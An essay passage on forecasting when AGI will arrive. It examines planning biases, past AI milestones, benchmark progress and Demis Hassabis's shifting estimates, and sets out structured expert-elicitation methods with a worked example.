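Researchers can also explain away an inconvenient class of past cases. In the assignment study, students who finished late gave reasons that were more temporary and more specific to the occasion than those given by students who finished on time. An AI researcher may similarly say that earlier predictions failed because computers were too slow, and that this no longer applies. That could well be true, but anyone in a field with a history of missed dates can offer this kind of explanation, so it needs its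 own evidence, such as signs that old problems can now be solved with more computing power.

### How the errors combine in a forecast

The table applies these findings to a forecast built from obstacles. The last column lists circumstances in which an error weakens or changes direction.

| Source of error | Likely effect on the AGI date | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy | Too early | Observers may be too pessimistic |
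| Naming parts | Later | Naming easy parts or final steps makes it earlier |
| Adding up separate durations | Later, and much too late if the work can overlap | The effect may be a useful correction if the first estimate was too short |
| Splitting the reasons for delay | Later | Splitting the routes to AGI makes it earlier |
| Judging a long chain as a whole | Too early | Multiplying hesitant probabilities makes it too late |
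| Anchoring | Towards the first number mentioned | Depends on whether that number was too low or too high |
| Narrow ranges | Mean too early, median unchanged | A range that also neglects quick solutions hides some early dates |
| Missing obstacles | Too early | Missing shortcuts make it too late |

The planning fallacy and the effect of adding up parts conflict most sharply, because adding up parts tends to lengthen estimates that the planning fallacy makes too short. An engineer at an AI company who lists the steps of her own project may underestimate how long each will take, and adding them up may offset the error. An outside forecaster who is already too cautious would become more so by doing the same. Whether listing the steps improves a forecast therefore depends partly on who makes the list. An interviewer could ask the expert to estimate the total both directly and as a sum of steps,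 then look for the reason behind any difference.

The size of the errors does not carry over to research obstacles. In the student studies alone, tasks took between 1.2 and 1.8 times as long as predicted. Those factors would turn a five-year estimate for an obstacle into anything from six to nine years, and any choice within that range would be arbitrary. The students also had deadlines, which strongly influenced when they finished, while a research field has no comparable deadline for solving a problem.

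Open research differs from the tasks in these experiments mostly in what people know about the steps. A student who underestimates how long a thesis will take knows that it consists of reading, analysis and writing, and that thousands of others have finished one. For some obstacles to AGI, nobody knows what the steps are or whether the obstacle is real. Experiments in which people overlook familiar steps should apply fairly well to the engineering part of the work, such as making a known method reliable. They are much less useful for judging estimates of how long the field will wait for an idea, because any error in those estimates wouldn't come from forgetting something the forecaster already knows.

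## What happened to obstacles named earlier

Researchers have been naming obstacles in AI for decades, and we know roughly when work on some of them began and when it succeeded. These cases are more like the obstacles that remain before AGI than student essays or construction projects are, but there are few of them.

### Three projects and their dates

The commenter who challenged Conjecture's six-month limit in 2023 cited AlphaGo, AlphaFold and OpenAI Five. The end date of each project depends on which success counts. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), a Brazilian press report, dates AlphaGo's victory over the champion Lee Sedol to 2016 and AlphaFold 2's advance in predicting protein structures to 2020. But AlphaGo had already beaten a weaker professional in October 2015.

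| Project | Work began | Success | Time taken | Commenter's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 2014 | October 2015 or March 2016 | 1 to 2 years | At least 1.5 years |
| AlphaFold | 2016 | November 2020 | 4 to 5 years | At least 3 years |
| OpenAI Five | November 2016 | April 2019, against the reigning world champions | 2.4 years | At least 2.5 years |

The commenter's figures are reasonably accurate. The AlphaFold figure was cautious, and the OpenAI Five figure was about a month too high.

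These durations cover only the projects that succeeded, and the problems were much older. Programmers had been writing Go programs since the late 1960s, and biologists had been trying to predict protein structures for about fifty years. Someone who named either problem in 1990 and predicted four years of work would have correctly estimated the length of the final project but missed the date by decades. Much of that time was not strictly start delay, because many people did serious work and failed. They lacked computing power, data and methods that arrived later for other reasons.

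The project durations are the better guide to how long an obstacle on today's list will take to solve only if the ingredients needed to solve it already exist, and nobody can be sure they do until a project succeeds.

### The weaknesses listed in October 2025

Khoja and Hiscott published their list of weaknesses before anyone knew which would last, so it is a fairer test than three famous successes. A year later, few of their figures have newer ones that they can be compared with.

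| Weakness | Figure in October 2025 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of the SPACE test, and people averaged 88.9% | No comparable score seems to be public |
| Intuitive physics | The best models barely beat chance on IntPhys 2 | No comparable score seems to be public |
| Spatial memory | GPT-5 scored 59.7% on MindCube | GPT-5.2 scored 69.2% on one part of a smaller version |
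| Hallucination | GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of SimpleQA questions | Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% correctly |
| Continual learning | GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero | Early experiments, described below |

The earlier extrapolation of SPACE scores had AI reaching the human average around June 2026. That date has passed, but the prediction remains unchecked.

The MindCube figure comes from Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, and covers only one type of question. It suggests progress but doesn't show how much of the gap remains. The SimpleQA figure, from a similar site called AI Stats, measures accuracy rather than hallucination. A model that answers 72.1% of questions correctly could decline to answer the rest or invent an answer to every one. Accuracy rose quickly, from 54% for a June 2025 Gemini model to 72.1% for its successor that November, but a model can improve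 this score by learning more facts while remaining just as likely to guess when it lacks the answer.

Khoja has since written, in a note on a repost of the article, that the latest models make him more confident in his forecast, but he gave no new scores. The published results for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition cover only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the overall score is rising on schedule.

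Continual learning is the hardest weakness to track, because a forecaster can't extrapolate from two scores of zero. An expert can still give a wide range for a problem that depends on a new idea, so chrhenning goes too far in *Continual Learning* by arguing that forecasting becomes impossible when an ability has no measurable trajectory.

In January 2026, Hassabis described the goal as a model that actually changes over time as it is used, and said the technique for this had "not been cracked yet". By November, researchers had demonstrated several ways of changing a trained model:

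- At Georgia Tech, a method called Synapse used one language model to write news articles and questions about invented events, then trained another model on them. Inc. Russia reports that accuracy on questions about these events reached 79% for Google's Gemma 3, compared with 54% for a leading alternative. The updated models sometimes remembered exact numbers less well, and nobody had tested the method on a continuous stream of real news.
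- A group at MIT had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit the weights of a much smaller model, the internal numbers that store what a model has learned. Its score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* quotes an outside researcher, Fazl Barez, who thought Astra could probably do this only because its training included earlier experiments by people.
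- Researchers at the University of Illinois and five other American universities had a model edit its own weights. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions of the model made no edit or damaged themselves.

None of these systems kept learning from one task to the next over weeks of ordinary use. In the Illinois experiment, every session started from the original weights, so the gains could not accumulate. Researchers are working on the problem in several ways, and their results make an early solution somewhat more plausible, but they are not evidence that the problem has been solved.

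### Benchmarks that lasted months

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), part of an annual review of AI, reports that AI systems now reach the top of evaluations within months, even when those evaluations were designed to be challenging for years. Three prominent benchmarks fit this description.

| Benchmark | Released | Best AI score at release | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
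| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | March 2025 | Low single digits | Above 80%, February 2026 | 11 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | July 2025 | About 5% | 98%, September 2026 | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games without instructions) | March 2026 | 0.37% | 62.7% or 99.9%, September 2026 | Under 6 months |

The FrontierMath result comes from OpenAI's own announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, had corrected and shortened the problem set by then, so the two scores are not for exactly the same test. But the difference between the scores is far too large for those revisions to explain.

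ARC-AGI-3 tests several abilities that appear on lists of obstacles to AGI. A player has to explore an unfamiliar game, work out its rules and goal, and plan a sequence of moves. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reported that people solved every game on the first attempt, while every leading model scored below 1%.

The scoring formula made the models look especially weak. It squares the ratio of human moves to AI moves, so a system that needs ten times as many moves as a person gets 1% for that level. A model could have completed every level and still scored only 0.4% if it took about sixteen times as many moves as people. A score that low doesn't show whether AI lacks an ability or uses it inefficiently, and the two would lead to very different estimates of the time to AGI.

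ARC Prize, which designed the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, expected AI to remain less efficient than people. It had studied the problem closely and tested about 500 people. Less than six months later, it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that, with one of the two test setups, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

### What a passed test leaves open

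Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 come from the same model using different software to manage its memory. In the standard setup, the model had to rely on notes it chose to carry forward, and its best score was 62.7%. The other setup preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories, and the best score rose to 99.9%. At the lowest reasoning setting above "none", switching from the standard setup to the other one raised the score from 17.5% to 98%.

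This evidence is hard to interpret for a forecaster who lists "memory" as an obstacle, because the surrounding software largely removed the difficulty for these games without giving the model a lasting memory of its own. Such software might also be enough for many jobs. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that large context windows and external retrieval can imitate persistent memory, but Khoja and Hiscott thought this approach impractical over weeks or months. A forecaster should check how long such a workaround keeps working before removing memory from the list.

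ARC Prize does not treat the result as proof of AGI. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real work often lacks. The same features make the games limited evidence about world models. Astra wrote compact descriptions of how each game worked and used them to plan, but that does not mean it can judge whether a video of a falling object is physically plausible.

A high score may also depend on the particular questions. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, and 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may have been harder, or Astra may have learned about the old ones in training. Either way, the original score overstated how reliably the model could exploit flaws it hadn't seen.

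Combining several tests does not remove the problem, because an average can hide a missing ability. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), GPT-5's working memory score is 100 for text, 50 across different kinds of input, 25 for images and 0 for sound. The ordinary average is 43.8, which suggests nearly half the ability. The geometric mean, which multiplies the parts and so drops sharply when one is zero, is 1.9. If AGI strictly requires every part, the geometric mean is a better guide to whether an obstacle remains, though it is little help in estimating how long the remaining work will take.

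Recent progress also looks less sudden on broader tests. Astra appears to make a leap on ARC-AGI-3, but on an index of many tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it six points above its predecessor and level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

### Self-driving cars

Driving shows how long an obstacle can last after the first convincing demonstrations. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and within a few years its cars were covering long distances on public roads with a person ready to take over. Waymo, the project's successor, opened a service without safety drivers to the general public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, eleven years after the project began. Deployment on a large scale took about seventeen years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes autonomous vehicles as having reached that stage, with promising early safety records.

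Reliability accounts for much of the difference. Suppose a system handles 90% of situations correctly, and every tenfold reduction in failures takes two years. Reaching 99.999% takes four such reductions, or eight years, but the 90% system is already good enough for an impressive demonstration video. People who consider an obstacle overcome at the first demonstration will therefore underestimate how long it lasts.

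Companies also made the problem easier by limiting where self-driving cars could go. The obstacle was overcome in 2020 if it is defined as "a commercial service without drivers", but not yet if it means driving anywhere a person can. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a dashboard that tracks the industry's progress towards full self-driving separately from its progress towards AGI.

Driving may be unusually slow to automate because mistakes on the road can kill people. A system that writes software or searches for proofs can fail often and still be useful if someone can check its work. The experience with self-driving cars is most relevant to obstacles such as reliability and consistency, and to definitions of AGI that include physical work or jobs where errors have serious consequences.

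### Hassabis's lists and dates

Demis Hassabis has repeatedly given both a list of missing capabilities and an estimate of the time to AGI. He ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he became chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and chair of the lab.

Demis Hassabis said in May 2023 that AGI could be "just a few years" away, according to Bove (2023), *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*. The transcript by Kantrowitz (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, confirms that he said "probably three to five years away" in January 2025. Later that year, he put the chance of AGI in the next five to ten years at perhaps 50%, according to a Turkish press report, Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*.

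Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) quotes Demis Hassabis's December estimate of "5 to 10 years" until AGI. He guessed that AGI would need larger models and one or two more breakthroughs on the scale of AlphaGo or the transformer. In January 2026, he repeated the estimate to Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*. Observer (2026) paraphrases his February estimate as five to eight years.

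In April, Demis Hassabis said there was a "very good chance" of AGI within five years, as quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. The next month, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now thought 2029 possible. Soon afterwards, at Stanford, Hassabis estimated "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year", as quoted in Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026).

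The estimate of two to three years comes from an October profile in *The Wall Street Journal*'s magazine. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) and several other outlets reported it.

| Date | Estimate | Implied arrival |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three to five years | 2028 to 2030 |
| Mid-2025 | Perhaps 50% in the next five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
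| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 |
| February 2026 | Five to eight years | 2031 to 2034 |
| April 2026 | Very good chance within five years | By 2031 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly sooner | 2029 or 2030 |
| June 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028 or 2029 |

Hassabis's forecast first moved several years later, then came back, and the latest dates lie within the range he gave in January 2025. Press reports of the October estimate mostly described it as a reduction from an earlier three to five years, which makes the forecast seem to have moved steadily closer. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) acknowledged that outlets disagreed about the earlier figures.

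The reported middle of the range fell from about four years in June to two and a half in October. Four months of that drop is time passing, so the expected date moved earlier by a little over a year.

Hassabis's list of obstacles changed much less. In January 2025, he named reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency and the ability to invent. In January 2026, he named continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context, and long-term reasoning and planning. Observer's February report lists planning, continual learning and consistency, and gives "true creativity" as the sign that AGI had arrived. The Decoder gives almost the same list for April.

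An obstacle can stay on the list under a similar name even after much progress on it. By February 2026, for example, he was asking for long-term planning, because systems could already pursue short-term goals. An interviewer who wants to track progress therefore has to ask how much of each problem remains.

### What could have moved his estimate

Faster research could bring the date of AGI forward even if every obstacle were still unsolved. In May 2026, Hassabis told Axios that coding agents were making engineers much more productive, which he called "soft self-improvement". That November, his successor at DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, similarly attributed the lab's faster progress to AI that helps develop later models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026).

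The earlier formula for converting effort to calendar time shows how large this effect could be. If the pace of research doubles every two years, five years of work at today's pace takes 2.9 calendar years, and ten years of work takes 4.3. Hassabis could therefore have shortened his estimate from about five years to about three without removing any obstacle from his list. The doubling time is an assumption, and he has published no such calculation.

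Computing power could also have moved the date. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese press report, says Hassabis called it the largest bottleneck in April. It is not among the capabilities he lists as missing, and more productive programmers would not remove that bottleneck. The report also connects his October estimate with progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs. That progress is encouraging for AI in science, but it is weak evidence about continual learning.

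His definition of AGI may have lengthened his estimates. In January of both years, he defined AGI as a system with all human cognitive capabilities. In 2026, he also required physical intelligence and said robots were still far from it. But he was already estimating five to ten years in 2025, so this addition is unlikely to be the main reason. Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, quoted the January definition to argue against the Stanford forecast and sided with the longer timeline. He does not expect AGI this decade.

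The test of invention also varies between reports. The Free Press Journal describes a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 and must derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Exame describes a system with the knowledge of 1901 that must make Einstein's 1905 discoveries.

An old plan may also anchor a forecast. When Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis in 2010, he predicted that AGI would take twenty years. In mid-2025, Hassabis said they were almost exactly on track, while giving a range of 2030 to 2035. In April 2026, he again said they were "pretty much on track". Someone who keeps giving the same year may have good independent reasons for it, but the year is then poor evidence that he worked it out from the obstacles.

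Finally, he speaks partly to influence people. He told Axios in May that some of his wording was deliberately "a little bit provocative", because he wanted governments and economists to prepare. He was referring to phrases such as "foothills of the singularity", not the date, but his comment is a reason to be cautious about small changes between interviews. He also gives most of his ranges without probabilities, so the numbers could change because he means something different by them, even if his view is the same.

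### The estimates made in 2023

In February 2023, one person estimated that "only about three years' worth" of research hurdles remained. If the three years began then and nothing else was needed, the hurdles should have been gone by February 2026. That month, Hassabis still named three hurdles and put AGI five to eight years away. The estimate looks worse if it meant three years of effort at the 2023 pace, because any acceleration since then should have cleared the hurdles sooner.

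The estimate covered only the research hurdles, so it is not quite a failed forecast of AGI. Nobody can tell whether it was right without knowing which hurdles its author had in mind.

Conjecture's staff gave a significant probability of AGI in less than five years, a period that ends in February 2028. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, that will count somewhat against their judgement, but "significant" could mean 20% as easily as 60%. Hassabis's latest range starts eight months after Conjecture's period ends.

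Their claim that no obstacle would take more than six months once people put effort into it is easier to assess. Khoja and Hiscott wrote in October 2025 that the leading companies were giving continual learning substantial attention and resources, and Hassabis said in January 2026 that DeepMind was working very hard on it. By November 2026, more than a year after Khoja and Hiscott's article, researchers had early experiments but no dependable solution. Continual learning is therefore a clear counterexample, unless AGI can do without it or a company has solved it in secret.

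Other forecasts from the exchange cannot be judged yet. The forecaster who expected AGI in about four years was predicting early 2027, and the commenter's median of eight to nine years falls in 2031 or 2032.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

Some people think AGI already exists. On 6 September 2026, days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* criticised both men. It said Huang's claim sounded like marketing. It also objected that Marcus had helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but argued instead from ten requirements in a bet, several of which seemed closer to superintelligence.

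| Standard for AGI | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| Huang's, which he did not state | Yes, according to Huang |
| ARC Prize: a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | ARC Prize does not claim that it does |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% across ten equally weighted abilities | No published score, but at most 90% if it still gets zero for long-term memory storage |
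| Hassabis: every human cognitive capability, including scientific and artistic invention | No, since he still expected a wait of two to three years in October |

By Huang's standard, the "three years' worth" estimate was about seven months too short, and Conjecture was right to take five years seriously. By Hassabis's standard, the three-year estimate was much too short, and whether Conjecture was right is undecided. Both men had access to the same public results. More than a fifth of the AI researchers in the Cybernews poll shared Huang's view, so it is not confined to people who sell chips.

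A dispute like this can also make obstacles seem to vanish or multiply. Someone who accepts Astra as AGI must conclude that lasting memory was never strictly necessary, while someone who also requires AGI to invent as Einstein did adds a new obstacle after researchers have just overcome the earlier ones. A forecaster can avoid both problems by writing the definition of AGI beside the list of obstacles and scoring the forecast against that definition, even if public usage has since changed.

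### Which obstacles people remember

People remember Go and protein structure because solving them made headlines, and self-driving cars because they were famously late. They have mostly forgotten the problems that larger models solved without a separate project, and those that researchers gave up on because they turned out not to matter. The first kind was solved quickly once progress began, and the second added no time, so leaving them out makes obstacles seem longer-lasting than they are. Leaving out problems that are still unsolved has the opposite effect.

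Problems with a clear test for success, such as beating the champion at Go, are also more likely to be recorded as solved. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. Reliability and generalisation can improve for years without a clear point at which they are solved. Such problems stay on lists partly because nobody has said what would count as solving them.

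A list written down in advance avoids choosing cases by their outcome. Hassabis's five items from January 2025 are a small example. In January and February 2026, he mentioned all five again in some form. That is about thirteen months for each item, or 5.4 years in total, without one clear removal. If every item had an independent, exponentially distributed duration, the chance of this would depend on the average duration:

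| Average time to remove an item | Chance that all five last thirteen months |
|---|---|
| Six months | 1 in 50,000 |
| Two years | 7% |
| Four years | 26% |
| Ten years | 58% |

The record is strong evidence against six months and moderate evidence against two years. It does little to distinguish four years from ten, the difference that matters most for Hassabis's current forecast. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests if the five problems depend on the same missing idea, because they would then be solved or remain unsolved together. Serious work on some of them may also have started late, in which case thirteen months overstates how long people have been trying to solve them. The calculation also counts a problem as unsolved until Hassabis stops mentioning it, so it ignores partial progress.

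## A procedure for eliciting added time

Interviewers have asked Hassabis both what is missing and when AGI will arrive, but his published answers don't connect the two. Structured elicitation could connect them. A facilitator asks several experts the same precisely worded questions and records their best guesses and how uncertain they are. Food safety agencies, drug companies and conservation researchers already use this method to estimate quantities for which they have little data.

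### Three established methods

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), in which four to eight experts discuss their estimates. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes the steps:

1. The facilitator collects the evidence in a dossier, and the experts agree on an exact definition of the quantity.
2. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, then a median, then the quartiles, which divide the possible values into four equally likely ranges.
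3. The facilitator fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers and shows them to the group, and the experts explain their differences.
4. The group agrees on the distribution that a rational impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion.

SHELF uses quartiles because people judge extreme probabilities badly. O'Hagan asked trainees how long a drive to Heathrow might take. One group gave a time they were 95% sure the drive would not exceed, and another gave a time they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes.

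In 2014, O'Hagan used SHELF with five experts to forecast long-term illness among people over 85 in 2035. The experts estimated only the change in the rate of illness, because data already existed for the current rate and the projected population. The organisers then combined the three. O'Hagan calls replacing a hard quantity with parts that are easier to judge "elaboration". A forecast built from obstacles applies elaboration to the date of AGI.

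In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts answer privately, see one another's anonymous answers, discuss them, and answer privately again. They don't have to agree, because the analyst averages their second answers. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) gives four questions for each quantity: what is the lowest plausible value, what is the highest, what is your best estimate, and how confident are you that the true value lies in your range?

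The analyst then rescales every range to the same confidence level, usually 80%. If an expert's best estimate is four years and she is 60% confident in a range of two to nine, the analyst multiplies the distance from four to each end by 80 ÷ 60. The new range is 1.3 to 10.7 years.

Cooke's classical method gives more weight to experts who have judged similar questions well. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) sets out the calculation. Experts first answer seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows but they do not. For each question, they give three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. With 20 seed questions, a calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the lowest value, nine between the lowest and middle values, nine between the middle and highest values, and one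 above the highest.

| | Below the range | Lower half | Upper half | Above the range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
| First invented expert | 2 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Second invented expert | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |

To get the score, the analyst compares the share s of true answers in each of the four bins with the expected share p:

G = 2N × Σ s × ln(s ÷ p), where N is the number of seed questions.

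The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a G at least this large. The analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The second expert's G is 12.4, which gives a score of 0.6%.

The analyst multiplies this calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, to get each expert's weight. Even if the second expert's information score were twice the first's, the first would get 69 times as much weight. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

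### How well the methods have performed

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested IDEA on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, such as starfish numbers and water temperatures. Seventy-six people gave first estimates, and 58 of them, in eight groups, completed the second round. On the 13 questions that could be scored, the typical group's 80% ranges contained the true value 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards. The groups' median error fell by about an eighth.

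The study had no control group that revised its answers without discussion, so a second look alone may explain the gain. The combined answers of all 58 people were no better than those of a typical group of five to nine. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, so an organiser of an AGI elicitation has little reason to recruit only the most eminent researchers.

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) compared methods on ten questions about motor neurone disease. Three specialists answered alone and then as a SHELF group. Lower figures are better in the first two columns, and higher figures are better in the last.

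| | Squared error of the median | Logarithmic score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Cooke's method | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

SHELF did best on the two scores that measure the whole distribution, and Cooke's method had the most accurate medians. The comparison used three experts and ten questions, so it is weak evidence for ranking the methods, but it does show how unstable Cooke's weights can be. One specialist got no weight, but would have had the largest share, 45%, if the researchers had left out four questions that asked for cases per 100,000 people instead of percentages.

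Cooke's method has the longest record. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 applications and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Weighting experts by performance gave more accurate and informative results than weighting them equally. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that an earlier comparison by Cooke and Goossens scored the competing methods with Cooke's own formula, on the same seed questions used to set the weights. Later tests held back some seed questions, but O'Hagan points out that they still measured predictions of seed questions, not of the quantities the experts were hired to judge.

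These methods have been used on problems close to research forecasting, but to estimate whether something will happen rather than when. Novartis and other drug companies use versions of SHELF to estimate whether a research programme will succeed, according to *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025). *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* describes the use of IDEA to predict which published findings will replicate.

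Medical researchers have asked experts to estimate how long patients will survive. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment* reports that every study that cited an existing protocol had to modify it significantly. An elicitation of research obstacles would need at least as much modification, because no one has the experience of AGI arriving that doctors have of patients dying.

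### Questions for an AGI interview

The procedure below is based on these methods and the evidence on bias. It is not an established protocol, and its accuracy is unknown. It works with one expert at a time, which SHELF also allows with trivial changes. The interviewer suggests no dates or durations, because any number could anchor the expert's estimate.

1. Definition: "AGI exists when one AI system can do any cognitive task as well as a typical professional in that field, including unfamiliar tasks. It need not control a robot or be on sale."
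2. Direct date: "How many years from today will AGI first exist? Give the shortest and longest plausible waits, then the wait that AGI is equally likely to beat or exceed. If AGI beats it, what shorter wait would be equally likely to prove too long or too short? If AGI exceeds it, what longer wait would be?"
3. Obstacles: "Which problems must researchers solve before AGI can exist? Which others would colleagues who disagree with you name?"
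4. Duplicates: "If researchers solved the first problem completely, would any of the second remain?" The interviewer then reverses the order, and merges the two if both answers are no.
5. Necessity: "What is the chance that AGI cannot exist until researchers solve this problem through dedicated work? Leave out cases in which larger versions of present systems would solve it anyway."
6. Start delay: "How many years will pass before a well-funded group makes this its main project? Say zero if one already has."
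7. Duration: "Once that work has begun, how many more years will it take at today's pace of research?" The expert gives a plausible range, a median and quartiles, as for the direct date.
8. Dependencies: "Which listed problems must researchers solve before work on this one can begin? If this one took twice as long as you expect, would you change your answers about any others?"
9. Hidden obstacles: "Once researchers have solved everything listed, what is the chance that they will find further problems they must solve? How long would those take in total?"
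10. Remaining work: "If researchers had solved every problem, known and unknown, how long would it take to build AGI?"
11. Pace: "How many years will it take for the pace of AI research to double, if it ever does?"
12. Added time: "If researchers solved this problem today and nothing else changed, how much sooner would AGI arrive?"

The interviewer asks for the direct date early so that the list of obstacles cannot influence it. For the third question, the interviewer can show a list collected from other experts after the interviewee has finished her own. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* describes a similar use of IDEA, in which participants submitted candidate issues and then scored the whole collection privately, before and after discussing it.

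Careful questioning about a long list of obstacles would exhaust the expert, so O'Hagan recommends it only for the quantities that matter most and describes how to find them. The interviewer first takes a rough estimate and a rough range for each obstacle. They then calculate the date from these estimates and recalculate it with each estimate moved, one at a time, to either end of its range. Obstacles that barely change the date can keep their rough figures.

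### One expert's answers

Suppose a machine-learning researcher answers the direct question with a median of 4 years and quartiles of 2.5 and 6.4. A lognormal distribution fits these exactly and gives an 80% interval of 1.6 to 9.8 years. She then lists five obstacles, but "lasting memory" duplicates "continual learning", so four remain.

| Obstacle | Chance it is necessary | When serious work can begin | Lower quartile, median and upper quartile |
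|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 80% | Already begun | 0.8, 2 and 4 years |
| Long-term planning | 60% | After continual learning | 0.4, 1 and 2 years |
| Reliability | 90% | Already begun | 2, 3 and 4.5 years |
| Scientific invention | 50% | In two years | 1.2, 3 and 6 years |
| Hidden obstacles | 50% | After all of the above | 0.8, 2 and 4 years |

She expects the pace of research to double every four years. Building AGI after the last solution would take one more year, mostly for training and testing, and faster research would not shorten it. The calculation also needs these assumptions:

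- Reliability has a lognormal duration with the stated quartiles. The others have exponential durations with the stated medians, which match her quartiles to within rounding.
- All durations and chances of necessity are independent, since she would not change her other answers if one problem ran late.
- If continual learning proves unnecessary, work on planning begins at once.
- Faster research shortens every duration equally but not the two-year start delay.
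- No war, ban or long pause interrupts the work.

This example is small enough to calculate numerically, which avoids the random error of a simulation. The median is 6.6 years of effort at today's pace. By then, there is an 87% chance that continual learning and planning are both solved, 91% for reliability and 81% for invention. Multiplying these gives about a 65% chance that all of them are solved, which is the overall chance if there are no hidden obstacles. If there are, the chance that researchers have solved those too is about 35%. Hidden obstacles are as likely to exist as not, so the overall chance is 50%.

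With the pace doubling every four years, 6.6 years of effort take 4.4 calendar years. Adding the final year gives a median of 5.4 years. The same steps turn the 10% and 90% points, 2.8 and 13.8 years of effort, into an 80% interval of 3.3 to 8.1 calendar years.

To find each obstacle's added time, the interviewer repeats the calculation as if researchers had already solved it. Treating scientific invention as solved moves the median eight months earlier, even though the interviewee considered it the least likely of the named obstacles to be necessary. It is often the last obstacle to be solved because work on it starts late and takes a long time. Continual learning and reliability add five months each, planning adds two and the hidden obstacles add eight. These sum to 2.3 years, but all the obstacles together delay the median by 4.4 years, because when one is removed, another usually still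 delays AGI.

When asked directly, she had said that continual learning would add two years. Two years is also her median for how long it would take on its own, so she had probably answered that question instead. The interviewer should point this out before using either figure.

### Reconciling the two dates

Her obstacle-based estimate has a median 1.4 years later than her direct estimate and a much narrower interval. The interviewer shows her both and asks, "When you gave your first estimate, what were you considering that isn't on the list? What on the list had you forgotten?"

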